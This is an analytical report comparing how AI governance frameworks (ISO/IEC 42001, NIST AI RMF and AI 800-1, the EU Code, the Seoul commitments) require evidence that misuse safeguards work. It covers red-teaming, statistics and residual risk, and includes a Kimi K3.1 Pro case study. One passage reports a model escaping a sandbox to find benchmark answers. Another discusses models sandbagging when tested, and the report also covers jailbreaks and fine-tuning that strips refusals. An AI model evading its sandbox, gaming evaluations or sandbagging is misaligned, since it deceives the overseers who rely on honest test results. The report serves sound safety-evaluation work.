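ISO/IEC 42001 has the bluntest wording of the seven documents. Clause 8.3, in the text that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted, requires an organisation to carry out its plan for treating AI risks and "verify its effectiveness". If a treatment proves ineffective, the organisation must review it, revalidate it and update the plan. It must also keep records of the results of all treatments.

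The standard specifies no test, sample size or pass mark, so the developer could send its 20 requests and record the result as verification. An auditor would have some grounds to object, because clause 9.1 requires the organisation to determine methods of measurement that "ensure valid results", and 20 requests cannot support a claim about a 5% failure rate. But the organisation decides what to measure and how, and the auditor would have to rely on general statistics to show that 20 requests are too few. The standard also defines effectiveness to cover completed activities as well as achieved results, which further weakens the auditor's position.

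Control A.6.2.4, on verification and validation, requires the organisation to "define and document verification and validation measures" and to specify criteria for using them. On a literal reading, an organisation meets the control by writing the measures down. The advice that it "should" evaluate the system against the criteria appears only in the Annex B guidance, which also suggests acceptable error rates, release criteria and test data that represent the "intended domain of use". Misuse, such as extracting a recipe for poison, is well outside that domain, so a company could follow the suggestion about test data and never test for it. The company could also leave the control out if it justified the omission.

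Clause 8.3 does not set a deadline for verifying effectiveness either. Control A.6.2.5 requires the organisation to ensure that "appropriate requirements are met prior to deployment", and the guidance gives passing verification measures as one possible requirement. The organisation must therefore verify effectiveness at some point, but doing so before release is only weakly recommended.

ISO/IEC 23894 covers treatment plans in clause 6.5.3 and monitoring and review in clause 6.6. The full text is behind a paywall, so its grades in this comparison are inferred from ISO 31000. ISO 31000 lists assessing a treatment's effectiveness as a separate step, after implementing the treatment and before deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It also warns that even a carefully designed treatment may not produce the expected outcome. On that basis, ISO/IEC 23894 recommends gathering evidence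 that a treatment works before anyone accepts the remaining risk. ISO 31000 covers risks of every kind, so it offers no method for testing a specific AI mitigation such as a filter.

In the AI RMF, MAP 4.2 comes closest to asking only for a list of controls. Under it, internal risk controls for the system's components "are identified and documented". MEASURE 1.2 goes further, with organisations regularly assessing the "effectiveness of existing controls", including reports of errors and potential impacts on affected communities. Under MEASURE 2.7, they evaluate and document the system's security and resilience, which should show whether it can withstand an attack. NIST does not specify who should carry out such an attack or how strong it should be.

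MEASURE 2.13, which is easy to misread, concerns the effectiveness of an organisation's "TEVV metrics and processes" (test, evaluation, verification and validation). In the hotel example, it would cover whether swinging the gate a hundred times is a good way to test a latch, and the latch itself could still be faulty. Checking the test is worthwhile because a bad test gives false comfort, but meeting MEASURE 2.13 does not prove that a company's mitigations work.

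MEASURE 2.6 implies that organisations should test their controls before release, although none of these outcomes states it explicitly. An organisation cannot demonstrate that residual risk is within tolerance without knowing how well its mitigations work.

In the Seoul commitments, signatories similarly promised to explain how they would identify and implement mitigations that keep risks within their thresholds, but evidence that the mitigations work is only recommended. Risk assessments, including those before deployment, "should" consider the efficacy of the mitigations in place, and companies "should" have processes to assess and monitor whether mitigations are adequate. Yet the signatories also promised, without any "should", to deploy a model only if they assess that its residual risks would stay below the thresholds. A company can't honestly make that assessment without some idea of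 how well its mitigations work, so in practice it has to take the recommended steps to keep the required promise.

### Attacking the safeguards before release

Under MEASURE 2.6 and 2.7, the Generative AI Profile suggests regularly evaluating whether people can get around safety measures (MS-2.6-007) and red-teaming the system, which means attacking it on purpose to find its weaknesses (MS-2.7-007). It also suggests verifying that fine-tuning, or further training on new data, has not damaged the safety and security controls (MS-2.7-008). Fine-tuning can undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests, so test results for the original model may not hold for a fine-tuned version.

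The same part of the Profile also includes MS-2.7-006, which is close to an implementation check. Under it, organisations measure the rate at which they carry out recommendations from security checks and incidents. However, an organisation could carry out every recommendation and be no safer if the recommendations were poor.

AI 800-1 has the most detailed account of how to attack a safeguard. In Practice 5.1, the U.S. AI Safety Institute advises developers to "establish evidence of safeguards' effectiveness before relying on them". This recommendation is firmer than much of the draft because it omits the word "consider". The evidence may come from red-teaming or from how well safeguards have worked on similar models already in use. An appendix explains that mitigations vary widely in effectiveness, so developers should base their reliance on them on empirical evidence.

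The documentation for Practice 5.1 is less demanding than the practice itself. It consists of a list of the safeguards in place and a summary of "any evidence available" about their efficacy. A developer with no evidence could complete the documentation by listing the safeguards and writing "none available" for the summary. A reader who checked only whether both documents existed would not notice that the developer had ignored the recommendation.

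Practice 4.2 describes the red-teaming itself. The team needs a fixed goal, but the invented developer can't ask testers to poison anyone. It can instead use a proxy task, such as obtaining full instructions for a harmless compound that takes similar steps to make. The U.S. AI Safety Institute advises that a proxy should be at least as easy as the real harm. If skilled testers fail at an easier task, a poisoner would probably fail at the real one, but failure at a proxy harder than the real harm would prove little. The developer would also have to set its filter to treat the harmless compound as forbidden, or the test wouldn't check the filter.

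The choice of testers matters as much as the task. Developers should choose testers for their ability to succeed, considering their expertise, their independence from the developer and any incentives that conflict with the goal. They should also define a measure of success and reward the team for achieving it, because a team paid a flat fee by a company eager to release has little reason to keep trying new ideas after many have failed.

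The U.S. AI Safety Institute says developers should then compare the team's skills, time and resources with those of a realistic attacker. Five testers working for two weeks have far fewer resources than thousands of people sharing techniques online for months. A developer can narrow the gap by giving the testers extra access to the model or by splitting a hard task into parts. Testers should know at least as much about the model as an attacker would, and the developer should state what it withheld from them. The Institute also suggests waiving terms of service and legal liability, because testers who fear a lawsuit will hold back.

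Other recommendations are that developers consider every level of access an attacker might have, from a limited online interface to the model's code and parameters, and find the lowest level at which the team succeeds. Developers should also consider testing the model with and without its safeguards. They should allow for the chance that someone will publish a way around a safeguard, and consider how quickly they could fix it.

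For each exercise, the documentation covers the risks it addressed, the team's goal, its members and their expertise, and the resources, access and time they had. These details let an outsider judge the result. A red team's lack of success is reassuring if ten chemists and security specialists worked for a month, but close to worthless as evidence if two employees spent an afternoon on it. However, the documentation need only give a "high-level summary" of the results, so a developer could leave out how many attempts the team made.

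Even a developer that follows all of this may not know whether its safeguards are good enough, because methods for judging them are still "nascent", as the U.S. AI Safety Institute acknowledges. According to a footnote, where the science is too immature to achieve an objective, the practices may serve mainly to move towards it. These limits explain why the draft sets no pass mark, but a developer could also cite them to excuse weak results.

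### Robustness under the EU Code

Under Measure 5.1 of the EU Code, signatories must use safety mitigations that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". Samwald and colleagues give fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaking (finding inputs that make a model ignore its safeguards) as examples of such pressure. Signatories must also take account of how they release the model. A filter on the company's servers may be adequate if people can use the model only through those servers. If anyone can download the model, users can run it without the filter and retrain it to stop refusing, so the filter and the refusal training would be close to useless.

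Measure 5.1 sets a standard for mitigations, and Appendix 3.3 sets the matching evidence requirement. Signatories must ensure that their evaluations assess how effective the safety mitigations are, including under attack. The breadth and depth of the assessment must be appropriate to how much the decision to accept the risk depends on particular mitigations. This provision comes closer than any other in the seven documents to requiring evidence that a mitigation lowers the risk by the amount relied on. For example, the invented developer could test its identity checks lightly if the model would be within its limit even without them, but it would need to test its filter severely if the decision depended almost entirely on that filter.

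The techniques must be at least state of the art, and signatories must take three matters into account:

- how far the mitigations work as planned
- how far people or models have circumvented, deactivated or subverted them
- how likely their effectiveness is to change in future

The Code also sets general rules for evaluations. Evaluations must have internal validity, meaning that their results are accurate in the test setting and free of flaws in method. A signatory may show this with, for example, large enough samples, measurements of statistical power (the chance that a test detects an effect that is really there) and repeated runs that vary the strength of the prompts and mitigations. Evaluators must be at least as good as the relevant misusers at drawing out what the model can do. For most risks and methods, the Code describes 20 business days as an appropriate minimum time for an evaluation.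 A company whose only evidence for its filter was 20 requests sent in one afternoon would have trouble meeting any of these standards.

Measure 7.3(2) requires signatories to describe, in the Model Report they send to the AI Office, every safety mitigation they have implemented, how the mitigations fulfil Measure 5.1, and what their limitations are. One limitation the Code mentions is that training a model on examples of bad behaviour may make future bad behaviour harder to identify. A signatory that sent only a list of filters would meet the first requirement and breach the other two. If it added only a brief description, such as a sentence stating that the filter resists known jailbreaks, the AI Office would have to decide whether "sufficiently robust" was justified, and the Code gives no failure rate to compare against.

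The Code treats security mitigations, which protect a model from theft and unauthorised access, somewhat differently, pairing each objective in Appendix 4 with a named measure. For instance, signatories are to reduce the risk of malware and of malicious use of portable devices through policies on removable media, such as USB sticks. Confirming that such a policy exists is only an implementation check, because people may not follow it. Appendix 4.5 also requires signatories to obtain assurance that the mitigations meet their security goal, through measures that include frequent red-teaming, rewards for outsiders who find flaws, and periodic tests of staff integrity.

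### Evidence that mitigations keep working

A test before release shows only how mitigations performed against the attacks known at the time. Clause 8.1 of ISO/IEC 42001 therefore requires organisations to monitor the effectiveness of their controls, and to consider corrective action if the controls do not achieve the intended results. Monitoring is graded as required, but corrective action is not, because organisations need only consider it. Clause 9.1 lets organisations decide when to measure, so they could measure a filter's effectiveness once a year even if attackers probe it every day.

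In the AI RMF, MANAGE 4.1 recommends that organisations implement post-deployment monitoring plans that include ways to capture and evaluate user input, respond to incidents and manage changes. This is broader than checking mitigations, and a company could handle many complaints without learning that its filter had stopped working. MEASURE 1.2 is more specific and recommends regularly assessing the controls themselves. In the Generative AI Profile, MS-2.7-009 is more specific still, recommending that organisations regularly verify that security measures remain effective and have not been compromised.

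If the invented developer's monitoring system reports no poisoning attempts in its first six months, the log can't show whether nobody tried or the system missed them. Practice 6.1 of the U.S. AI Safety Institute's AI 800-1 advises developers to assess their misuse detection systems periodically, including by red-teaming. To tell which explanation is right, the developer could have testers pose as poisoners on ordinary accounts and count how many the system catches. It should also document how it determines whether its monitoring works.

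Practice 6.1 applies this only to detection. For other safeguards, Practice 2.1 recommends in general terms that developers keep reassessing what is necessary as monitoring results come in. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Comments on NIST AI 800-1* (2025) proposed filling the gap with a new Practice 6.6, under which developers would continuously monitor how well they detect, respond to and mitigate misuse. They would study the cases they caught, the cases they initially missed and why mitigations failed, then close the gaps and share the lessons. This addition is sensible because real failures are probably the best evidence a developer will have about its safeguards, and the draft does not explicitly ask for an analysis of them.

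The EU Code requires signatories to monitor their models on the market for signs that a risk may no longer be acceptable. If they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined their case for accepting the risks, they must update the Model Report and repeat the full assessment. Such grounds include serious incidents and near misses. For their most capable models, signatories must also provide an updated report at least every six months.

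The six-month rule does not apply if the model's capabilities, behavioural tendencies and affordances (roughly, the tools and access it has) have not changed. This exception makes sense for capability tests but less sense for mitigations, which can weaken while the model stays the same. For example, a filter becomes less effective when people find a new family of jailbreaks. The signatory would then have to rely on the general duty to update, which applies only once it has grounds for concern, and a signatory that isn't looking for new jailbreaks may not have any.

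| Document | Implementation check | Effectiveness evidence before release | Effectiveness evidence after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI RMF | Recommended | Implied | Recommended |
| Generative AI Profile | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended |
| AI 800-1, second draft | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended, mainly for detection |
| ISO/IEC 23894 (inferred from ISO 31000) | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended |
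| ISO/IEC 42001 | Required | Recommended, weakly | Required |
| Seoul commitments | Implied | Recommended | Recommended |
| EU Code | Required | Required | Required |

### What commenters wanted NIST to add

Several organisations asked NIST for stronger evidence about safeguards when it consulted on AI 800-1. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), a Berkeley research group that focuses on the dangers of very advanced AI, commented on the first draft. It wanted developers to define measures that test whether planned or existing safeguards are adequate, such as whether someone can jailbreak a model without the monitoring system detecting it. This tests two mitigations together, which is closer to how they work in practice. A jailbreak that gets an answer may be tolerable if the user's account is closed within a minute, but not if nobody notices it.

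MIRI also doubted the value of such tests. It argued that evaluations were so uncertain that their results might not usefully inform decisions, and it warned against a false sense of security. For the most severe risks, it recommended that NIST call for an independently assessed safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. The nuclear and aviation industries already use safety cases.

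Schuett and colleagues made a similar request for the most capable models, which they suggested could mean those trained with more than 10^26 operations. They argued that a safety case forces developers to explain both what they have done and why it is sufficient. The invented developer's page about its filter would fail as a safety case because it contains no argument from "the filter is running" to "the risk is below 0.05". The developer would have to supply the missing steps, such as how many dangerous requests get through and how many of those would lead to a poisoning, and critics could then challenge each step.

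They also asked NIST to recommend that developers validate their evaluations. Their example was a model that scores well on a test of weapons knowledge because it has memorised the answers. Similarly, a safeguard such as a filter will look much better than it is if the developer trained it on the requests that testers later use.

The second draft did not adopt safety cases as a practice. The closest requirement is in the documentation for Practice 2.1, where developers describe the adequacy of their mitigations. A developer could do this with a full safety case, or with a paragraph that simply asserts the mitigations are adequate.

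The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital-rights organisation in Washington, praised the second draft for insisting on empirical evidence. It asked NIST to encourage developers to include independent experts in their red teams, arguing that employees have a strong interest in the outcome. It also warned that vague or high-level documentation can easily fail to achieve its purpose, and asked NIST to explain what each document was for. Such an explanation would help with the list of safeguards under Practice 5.1. If NIST said that the list exists so that readers can match each safeguard to its evidence, a list without evidence would be plainly incomplete.

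### The UK institute's five steps

Some of the missing method comes from voluntary guidance by the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests the safeguards of advanced models before and after release. (It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025 and is separate from the American body of that name.) Its *Principles for safeguard evaluation* draws on this testing experience to set out a five-step process for developers. The underlying paper, *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, comes with a template of questions for developers to answer.

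A developer begins by stating what its safeguards must achieve, against whom and on what assumptions. The institute's method turns a rule for users, such as "Users may not use the model to make poisons", into a requirement that the safeguards prevent them from doing so. The invented developer might add that it assumes a lone person with no training in chemistry and several months to spare. This step matters because the safeguards can then fail a test. Under clause 8.3 of ISO/IEC 42001, by contrast, a company could run a test and decide afterwards what counts as effective.

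Next, the developer lists its safeguards. The AI Security Institute distinguishes system safeguards, which stop people who have access from getting harmful output, from access safeguards, which stop dangerous people from getting access. Maintenance safeguards keep both kinds working over time. The hypothetical developer has a filter and refusal training as system safeguards and identity checks as an access safeguard, but it has no maintenance safeguards. It might add a process for updating the filter whenever someone publishes a new jailbreak.

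The third step, after the list, is to gather evidence that the safeguards are sufficient. This can include red-teaming the safeguards individually or all together, testing them on existing sets of requests, and running automated attacks that use AI. Outsiders should either gather some of the evidence or assess what the developer has gathered. Using several kinds of evidence helps because each has a different weakness. Rerunning a fixed set of requests after every update is cheap but misses new attacks. Red teams find those, but they are expensive and their results depend on who is on the team.

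The developer then plans regular reassessments, since new jailbreaks can defeat safeguards that were adequate at release. Finally, it decides whether the evidence and the plan justify the claim that the safeguards meet the requirements and will continue to do so. The institute recommends that the developer write down this justification, show it to relevant third parties for criticism, and perhaps publish a redacted version.

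A developer could follow the five steps and still not know how to estimate the level of risk from a red team's results. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* addresses this with an example safety case for safeguards against misuse, in which a hypothetical developer uses red-teaming to estimate how much effort it takes to evade the safeguards. The developer then uses that estimate in a model of how much the effort would deter or delay people who want to cause harm.

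Effort is a more useful measure than a block rate for the invented developer. The developer can't tell from a 95% block rate what a patient poisoner would achieve. If it knows that skilled testers needed, say, 60 hours to get one full set of instructions, it can estimate how many of the people it worries about would persist that long. That estimate is still partly guesswork, because red teaming can't measure real attackers' patience. But it is now written down as a separate step, so critics can see it and the developer can revise it once monitoring shows how long real attackers keep trying.

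## Measuring risk with and without mitigations

The most direct way to show that a mitigation works is to run the same test with and without it. If nothing else changes, the difference in the results is the mitigation's effect. Suppose skilled testers needed 60 hours to get past the invented developer's safeguards. That figure would be more informative if the developer also knew that the same testers needed ten minutes with the safeguards off.

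The developer writes 400 requests for help making a poison. To get the pre-mitigation result, it sends them to a version of the model with no refusal training and no filter, which helps with 320 of them, or 80%. The developer then sends the same 400 requests to the version it plans to release, which helps with 12, or 3%.

The 3% would be hard to interpret on its own, because it could reflect either effective safeguards or a model with little knowledge of chemistry. If the pre-mitigation result had been 4%, or 16 requests, the safeguards would have made almost no difference, and the danger could return as soon as the developer trained a version with more of that knowledge. A pre-mitigation result of 80% shows that the model is dangerous without its safeguards, so any decision to release it depends heavily on them.

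### Which documents ask for the comparison

Of the seven documents, only the EU Code requires signatories to measure risk both with and without mitigations. Under Measure 7.3(1)(d), a signatory's Model Report must compare the systemic risks with safety and security mitigations in place to those "with the model fully elicited". Samwald and colleagues define elicitation as technical work that systematically enhances what a model can do, so that evaluators can measure the full range of abilities and behaviour it could probably reach.

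Elicitation matters because a model rarely shows everything it can do when someone simply types in a question. Under Appendix 3.2, evaluators might allow the model more computing time per answer, give it tools, write better prompts or train it further. They might also add scaffolding, software that lets a model plan and act over many steps. Signatories must match the skills of likely misusers, and must also at least match the tools and software they expect people to use with the model. If the invented developer plans to connect its model to a search engine, it should run the test with one connected.

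Measure 7.3(1)(d) doesn't explicitly require mitigations to be off when the model is "fully elicited". But a refusal doesn't show what the model can do, and other parts of the Code support the stricter reading that mitigations must be off. Appendix 3.4 requires evaluators to have adequate access to the model, including, as appropriate, the version with the fewest safety mitigations. This may be a "helpful-only" version, which follows instructions and hasn't been trained to refuse harmful ones. Evaluators must also have the resources to find refusals that make the model look less capable than it is.

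Measure 7.3(1)(d) requires a comparison of risks, so the developer could not satisfy it by reporting only the 80% and 3% success rates. It would also have to turn each rate into an estimate of harm. The scores fall under Measure 7.3(1)(e), which requires signatories to report all relevant evaluation results and explain how scores compare across model versions and test settings.

Independent evaluators can repeat the comparison after release. Measure 3.5 requires signatories to give an adequate number of them free access to the most capable version on the market and to the matching version with the fewest safety mitigations. This does not apply to a model that the signatory has shown to be about as safe as, or safer than, an earlier model that qualifies as a safe reference.

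In recommendation 8 under Practice 4.2 of AI 800-1, the U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests that developers consider testing with and without safeguards. The other five documents do not call for this comparison. An organisation could meet all their provisions on effectiveness by testing only the finished system, with its mitigations on.

| Document | Comparison with and without mitigations | Closest provision |
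|---|---|---|
| AI RMF | Absent | MEASURE 2.6: show that residual risk is within tolerance |
| Generative AI Profile | Absent | MS-2.7-008: verify that fine-tuning has not damaged controls |
| AI 800-1, second draft | Recommended, weakly | Practice 4.2, recommendation 8 |
| ISO/IEC 23894 (inferred from ISO 31000) | Absent | Assess whether a treatment is effective |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Absent | Clause 8.3: verify the effectiveness of the treatment plan |
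| Seoul commitments | Absent | Risk assessments should consider the efficacy of mitigations |
| EU Code | Required | Measure 7.3(1)(d) |

Of the five, the Generative AI Profile comes closest to measuring risk with and without mitigations, since checking for damage from fine-tuning involves testing the model before and after. However, fine-tuning changes the model, and the controls stay on during both tests.

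The omission is reasonable in the AI RMF, its Profile and the two ISO/IEC standards because they also apply to organisations that buy AI systems from others. A hospital that licenses a chatbot, for example, usually can't switch off the supplier's safeguards. This reason is much weaker for the Seoul commitments, which address companies that develop the most advanced models themselves.

### How precise the two figures are

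A different set of 400 requests would have given a slightly different result, so the developer should report a range around the 3%. The Wilson method, a standard way to calculate such a range for a proportion, works well when the proportion is small. For an observed proportion *p* in *n* trials, the limits are:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 95% confidence, *z* is 1.96. With *p* = 0.03 and *n* = 400, the interval runs from about 1.7% to 5.2%. The same formula gives about 76% to 84% for the pre-mitigation result. The intervals are far apart, so the safeguards clearly have a large effect.

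The size of that effect is less certain. The rate fell from 80% to 3%, about a 27-fold reduction. If the true rate with safeguards is 5.2%, the reduction is only about 15-fold, and if it is 1.7%, the reduction is more than 45-fold. A developer whose release decision relied on a 20-fold reduction would not yet have the evidence for it, even though the central estimate is above 20-fold.

Suppose the developer improves its filter and the model helps with none of the 400 requests. The developer still can't conclude that the rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of no successes in 400 requests is (1 − *p*)^400. That chance drops to 5% when *p* is about 0.75%, so any higher rate would probably have produced at least one success. The rule of three is a shortcut to the same answer. It puts the upper 95% limit at about 3/*n* after *n* trials without a success, which here is 3/400.

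These calculations treat the requests as independent. Sending 40 requests ten times each also produces 400 results, but is a weaker test because a filter that misses a request once will often miss it again. Repeated runs are still useful for measuring how much a model's answers vary.

An average can also hide a weak spot. Suppose the 400 requests cover ten types of poison, with 40 requests for each, and all 12 successes concern the same type. The model would then help with 30% of requests about that poison, and anyone trying to misuse the model would have good reason to focus on that type. The developer should therefore check which requests succeeded as well as how many.

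### What the comparison cannot show

The interval of 1.7% to 5.2% accounts only for chance in the selection of requests, and it applies only if future requests resemble the 400. Attackers who adapt could succeed far more often. The developer can test this with a third run, in which a red team can adapt to the safeguards, and report the result beside the other two.

Overlap between test data and training data can distort both figures, making the 3% too low if it affects the filter and the 80% too high if it affects the model. To prevent this, Samwald and colleagues suggest keeping test data separate from training data and respecting canary strings, which are unique markers that test creators put in their files so that developers can find those files and exclude them from training.

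A model can also obtain answers during a test. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, recalls that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, drew scrutiny in August 2026 after it escaped from a sandbox (an isolated test environment) and found a benchmark's answers online. A score obtained that way is weak evidence of whether the model could have solved the tasks itself, but the model's behavior reveals another ability that the developer should worry about.

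The opposite problem is a pre-mitigation result that is too low because the testers did not elicit the model's full capabilities. Suppose the invented developer switched off its filter but left the refusal training in place, and the model helped with 80 of the 400 requests. The developer would report a fall from 20% to 3%, which understates the combined effect of the safeguards. More seriously, it might decide that the model needs little protection against theft because it can help with only a fifth of the requests, when the true figure is four-fifths.

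The original comparison also changed two mitigations at once, so it does not show how much the refusal training and the filter each contributed. The developer could find out by testing each one alone. Suppose the model helps with 80 requests with only refusal training and 48 with only the filter. Refusal training then lets through a quarter of the 320 requests that the unprotected model helps with, and the filter lets through 15%. If they fail independently, together they should let through 15% of 80, or 12, which matches the original result. The tests would also show that a filter outage would raise the share of requests the model helps with from 3% to 20%. If refusal training had instead failed on all 48 requests that the filter missed, all 48 would have got through, and refusal training would have added nothing to the filter.

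Neither run tests the developer's third mitigation, identity checks, because the testers already have accounts. The developer would need a separate test in which people try to open accounts they should be denied.

A model may also be able to tell when someone is testing it, an ability that Samwald and colleagues list among the possible sources of systemic risk. If the model deliberately underperforms (known as sandbagging) in the run without mitigations, that run will understate the risk. The run with mitigations will also understate it if the model refuses more strictly in tests than with ordinary users. A large gap between the two runs therefore doesn't rule out either error. Appendix 3.2 requires signatories to use techniques that minimise the risk of such deception. They can also read step-by-step records of the model's actions, which may show that it treated the task as a test. A filter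 that runs as separate software is less affected, since it normally applies the same rules to every request.

### A real case: Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI published a comparison of this kind in October 2026, when it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model is open-weight, so anyone can download its parameters and run or modify it. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a version of Kimi K3 with substantially more post-training, the stage after a model's initial training on large amounts of data.

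*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot found the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as post-training increased. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Before the open release, it removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

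To measure the effect, Moonshot compared the released model with a version trained without the removal. Its in-house test uses recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the program, its source code and a short hint, and has to make the program run code of the model's choosing. It passes a task if it succeeds within three attempts. The last column below gives Moonshot's percentages as numbers of tasks passed, assuming the test has 21 tasks.

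| Model | Tasks solved | Equivalent out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% | 18 |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% | 7 |

All four percentages match whole numbers of tasks out of 21, which suggests that the test has 21 tasks or a small multiple of 21. If it has 21, the model succeeded on two fewer tasks with the removal. The Wilson intervals would be about 71% to 97% without the removal and 60% to 92% with it, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Even with 42 tasks and a difference of four, the evidence would be weak. Maier concludes that the removal had a "measurable but limited effect". Any effect was certainly limited, but the test is too small to establish that the removal had one.

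Taken at face value, the scores still show a weak mitigation. Additional training without the removal raised the score from 33.3% to 90.5%, and the removal reduced that 57-point increase by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. Moonshot also removed two kinds of material at once, so the comparison doesn't show which removal mattered more.

The gap between K3's 33.3% and K3.1 Pro's 81% shows how much capability remains in the released model compared with its predecessor. It does not measure the effect of the mitigation, because K3.1 Pro also had much more post-training than K3. Even 21 tasks are enough to show that K3.1 Pro is much better than K3 at exploiting software flaws, despite the removal. The interval for K3 would be about 17% to 55%, entirely below the one for K3.1 Pro.

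Removing training data was a reasonable mitigation to try for an open-weight model, because users cannot undo it as easily as they can leave out a filter. But they can train the model further, and a test of the released version doesn't measure what the model could do after that training. For such a model, "fully elicited" should include further training, since Appendix 3.2 requires signatories to match what misusers could do.

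Moonshot's stated aim, quoted in *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026), was to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It did not claim to have made the model harmless. It said that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. On Moonshot's own test, K3.1 Pro scored above DeepSeek's open model before the removal and below it afterward, though the difference may be a single task in either direction. Moonshot's argument is about marginal risk, so a high score can be consistent with it. But the mitigation left the model solving four tasks in five, so it would be little help to a company that had set an absolute limit on hacking ability.

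Government tests also point to a large increase in capability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested K3 on an attack against a simulated company network. K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5, according to NIST. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June 2026, on three newer and better-defended simulated networks. K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to reach that level, though neither model completed AISI's hardest network. These networks differ from the earlier one, so the results do not precisely measure the improvement over K3, but they show that someone who downloads K3.1 Pro gets hacking ability close to the best that closed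 models offered less than six months earlier.

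## Estimating and stating the risk that remains

In the hypothetical developer's tests, the success rate was 80% without mitigations and 3% with them. These rates alone don't measure risk, which also depends on how many people will make dangerous requests, how often each will try, and how many will go on to hurt anyone. The seven documents differ on whether a company must estimate the residual risk and write it down, and the AI RMF has two definitions of it.

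### Two definitions in one framework

NIST's AI RMF defines residual risk in two ways. Its chapter on framing risk uses ISO Guide 73's definition, the risk "remaining after risk treatment", but outcome MANAGE 1.4 defines it as "the sum of all unmitigated risks".

The two definitions can give different answers when a mitigation removes only part of a risk. At the hotel, the fence with the better latch lowers the pool risk from 1 in 20 to 1 in 2,000 per season. Suppose the hotel also has a balcony with a low rail, where a child has a 1 in 5,000 chance of falling, and the owner does nothing about it. Under the Guide 73 definition, both risks count, so the total is 7 in 10,000, with 5 from the pool and 2 from the balcony. Read literally, the MANAGE 1.4 definition covers only the balcony, because the owner has mitigated the pool risk. She would report 2 in 10,000 and omit the remaining pool risk,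 even though it is larger.

A more generous reading takes "unmitigated" to mean whatever part of each risk remains after mitigation, so both definitions give 7 in 10,000. NIST's commentary doesn't settle which reading is right. *Manage*, a section of the voluntary Playbook that accompanies NIST's AI RMF, describes residual risks as those an organisation chooses to accept or transfer. It suggests recording which risks the organisation has accepted, transferred or given only "minimal mitigation". A hundredfold reduction is more than minimal, so the pool could be left off this list too. NIST plans to update the Playbook after it revises the AI RMF, which would be a good time to choose one definition. Until then, the Guide 73 definition is safer because a partly mitigated risk still counts towards the total.

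The Playbook is right to include transferred risks, because insurance against lawsuits shifts a developer's financial loss to the insurer without reducing the number of people harmed.

One advantage of the MANAGE 1.4 definition is that it calls for a sum, because a list of separate risks can hide a large total. But risks can only be added in a common unit. The hotel can add its two risks because both are injuries to children. A developer can't add poisonings to leaks of medical records without deciding how many leaks are as bad as one poisoning, and the AI RMF gives no method for deciding this.

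MANAGE 1.4 is also limited to residual risks to "downstream acquirers of AI systems and end users", meaning organisations that obtain the system and people who use it. A poisoner's victim may be neither, so the invented developer could satisfy the wording without mentioning the main danger of its model. However, the framing chapter does mention affected communities.

### What the AI RMF implies about the estimate

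MANAGE 1.4 recommends documenting residual risk but doesn't mention estimating it. A developer could document the risk by writing only "some risk of misuse remains". MEASURE 2.6 is stronger, because an organisation can't show that residual risk is within its tolerance unless it expresses both in the same terms. If the tolerance is 0.05 serious incidents a year and the testers report that 3% of requests succeed, the organisation can't tell whether the risk is within its tolerance.

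Three other parts of the framework affect what the estimate should contain. In MAP 5.1, NIST recommends documenting the likelihood and magnitude of each impact, but doesn't specify whether to do this before or after mitigation. It also advises organisations to attach measures of uncertainty to their performance assessments, in the introduction to the MEASURE outcomes, and to document the risks they will not or cannot measure, in MEASURE 1.1. An organisation that followed all three would have an estimate, a range and a list of unmeasured risks, but would have to assemble them from different parts of the framework.

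The Generative AI Profile has no suggested action under MANAGE 1.4. It covers only some of the AI RMF's outcomes, and NIST wrote that future revisions would cover more. The closest action, under MANAGE 1.3, is to document trade-offs and measurement results for risks within the organisation's tolerance. Those records would help a company write a statement of residual risk, but it could file its test scores without ever writing one. NIST also warns in the Profile that some known risks of generative AI are difficult to estimate because the models have so many kinds of users and uses. The warning is fair, and this difficulty makes the lack of advice on MANAGE 1.4 more serious.

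### AI 800-1 and the missing word

In Practice 5.2 of AI 800-1, the U.S. AI Safety Institute advises developers to evaluate misuse risk with the safeguards in place, "to assess the remaining 'residual risk'", and to use the result when choosing how to deploy the model. They should already have a first estimate from Practice 1.3, which recommends assessing the likelihood and impact of each threat before development, based on how many malicious people there may be, what they want and what other obstacles they face. Under Practice 5.2, they update that estimate with test results and with experience of similar models already in use. If they then add another safeguard, they should consider testing and assessing the risk again.

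An estimate of residual risk applies to a specific deployment. Suppose 200 would-be poisoners a year would use a public app, but only two would be among the thousand vetted chemists using a restricted version. Other things being equal, the chemists' version has a hundredth of the public app's residual risk, even though the test score is 3% for both.

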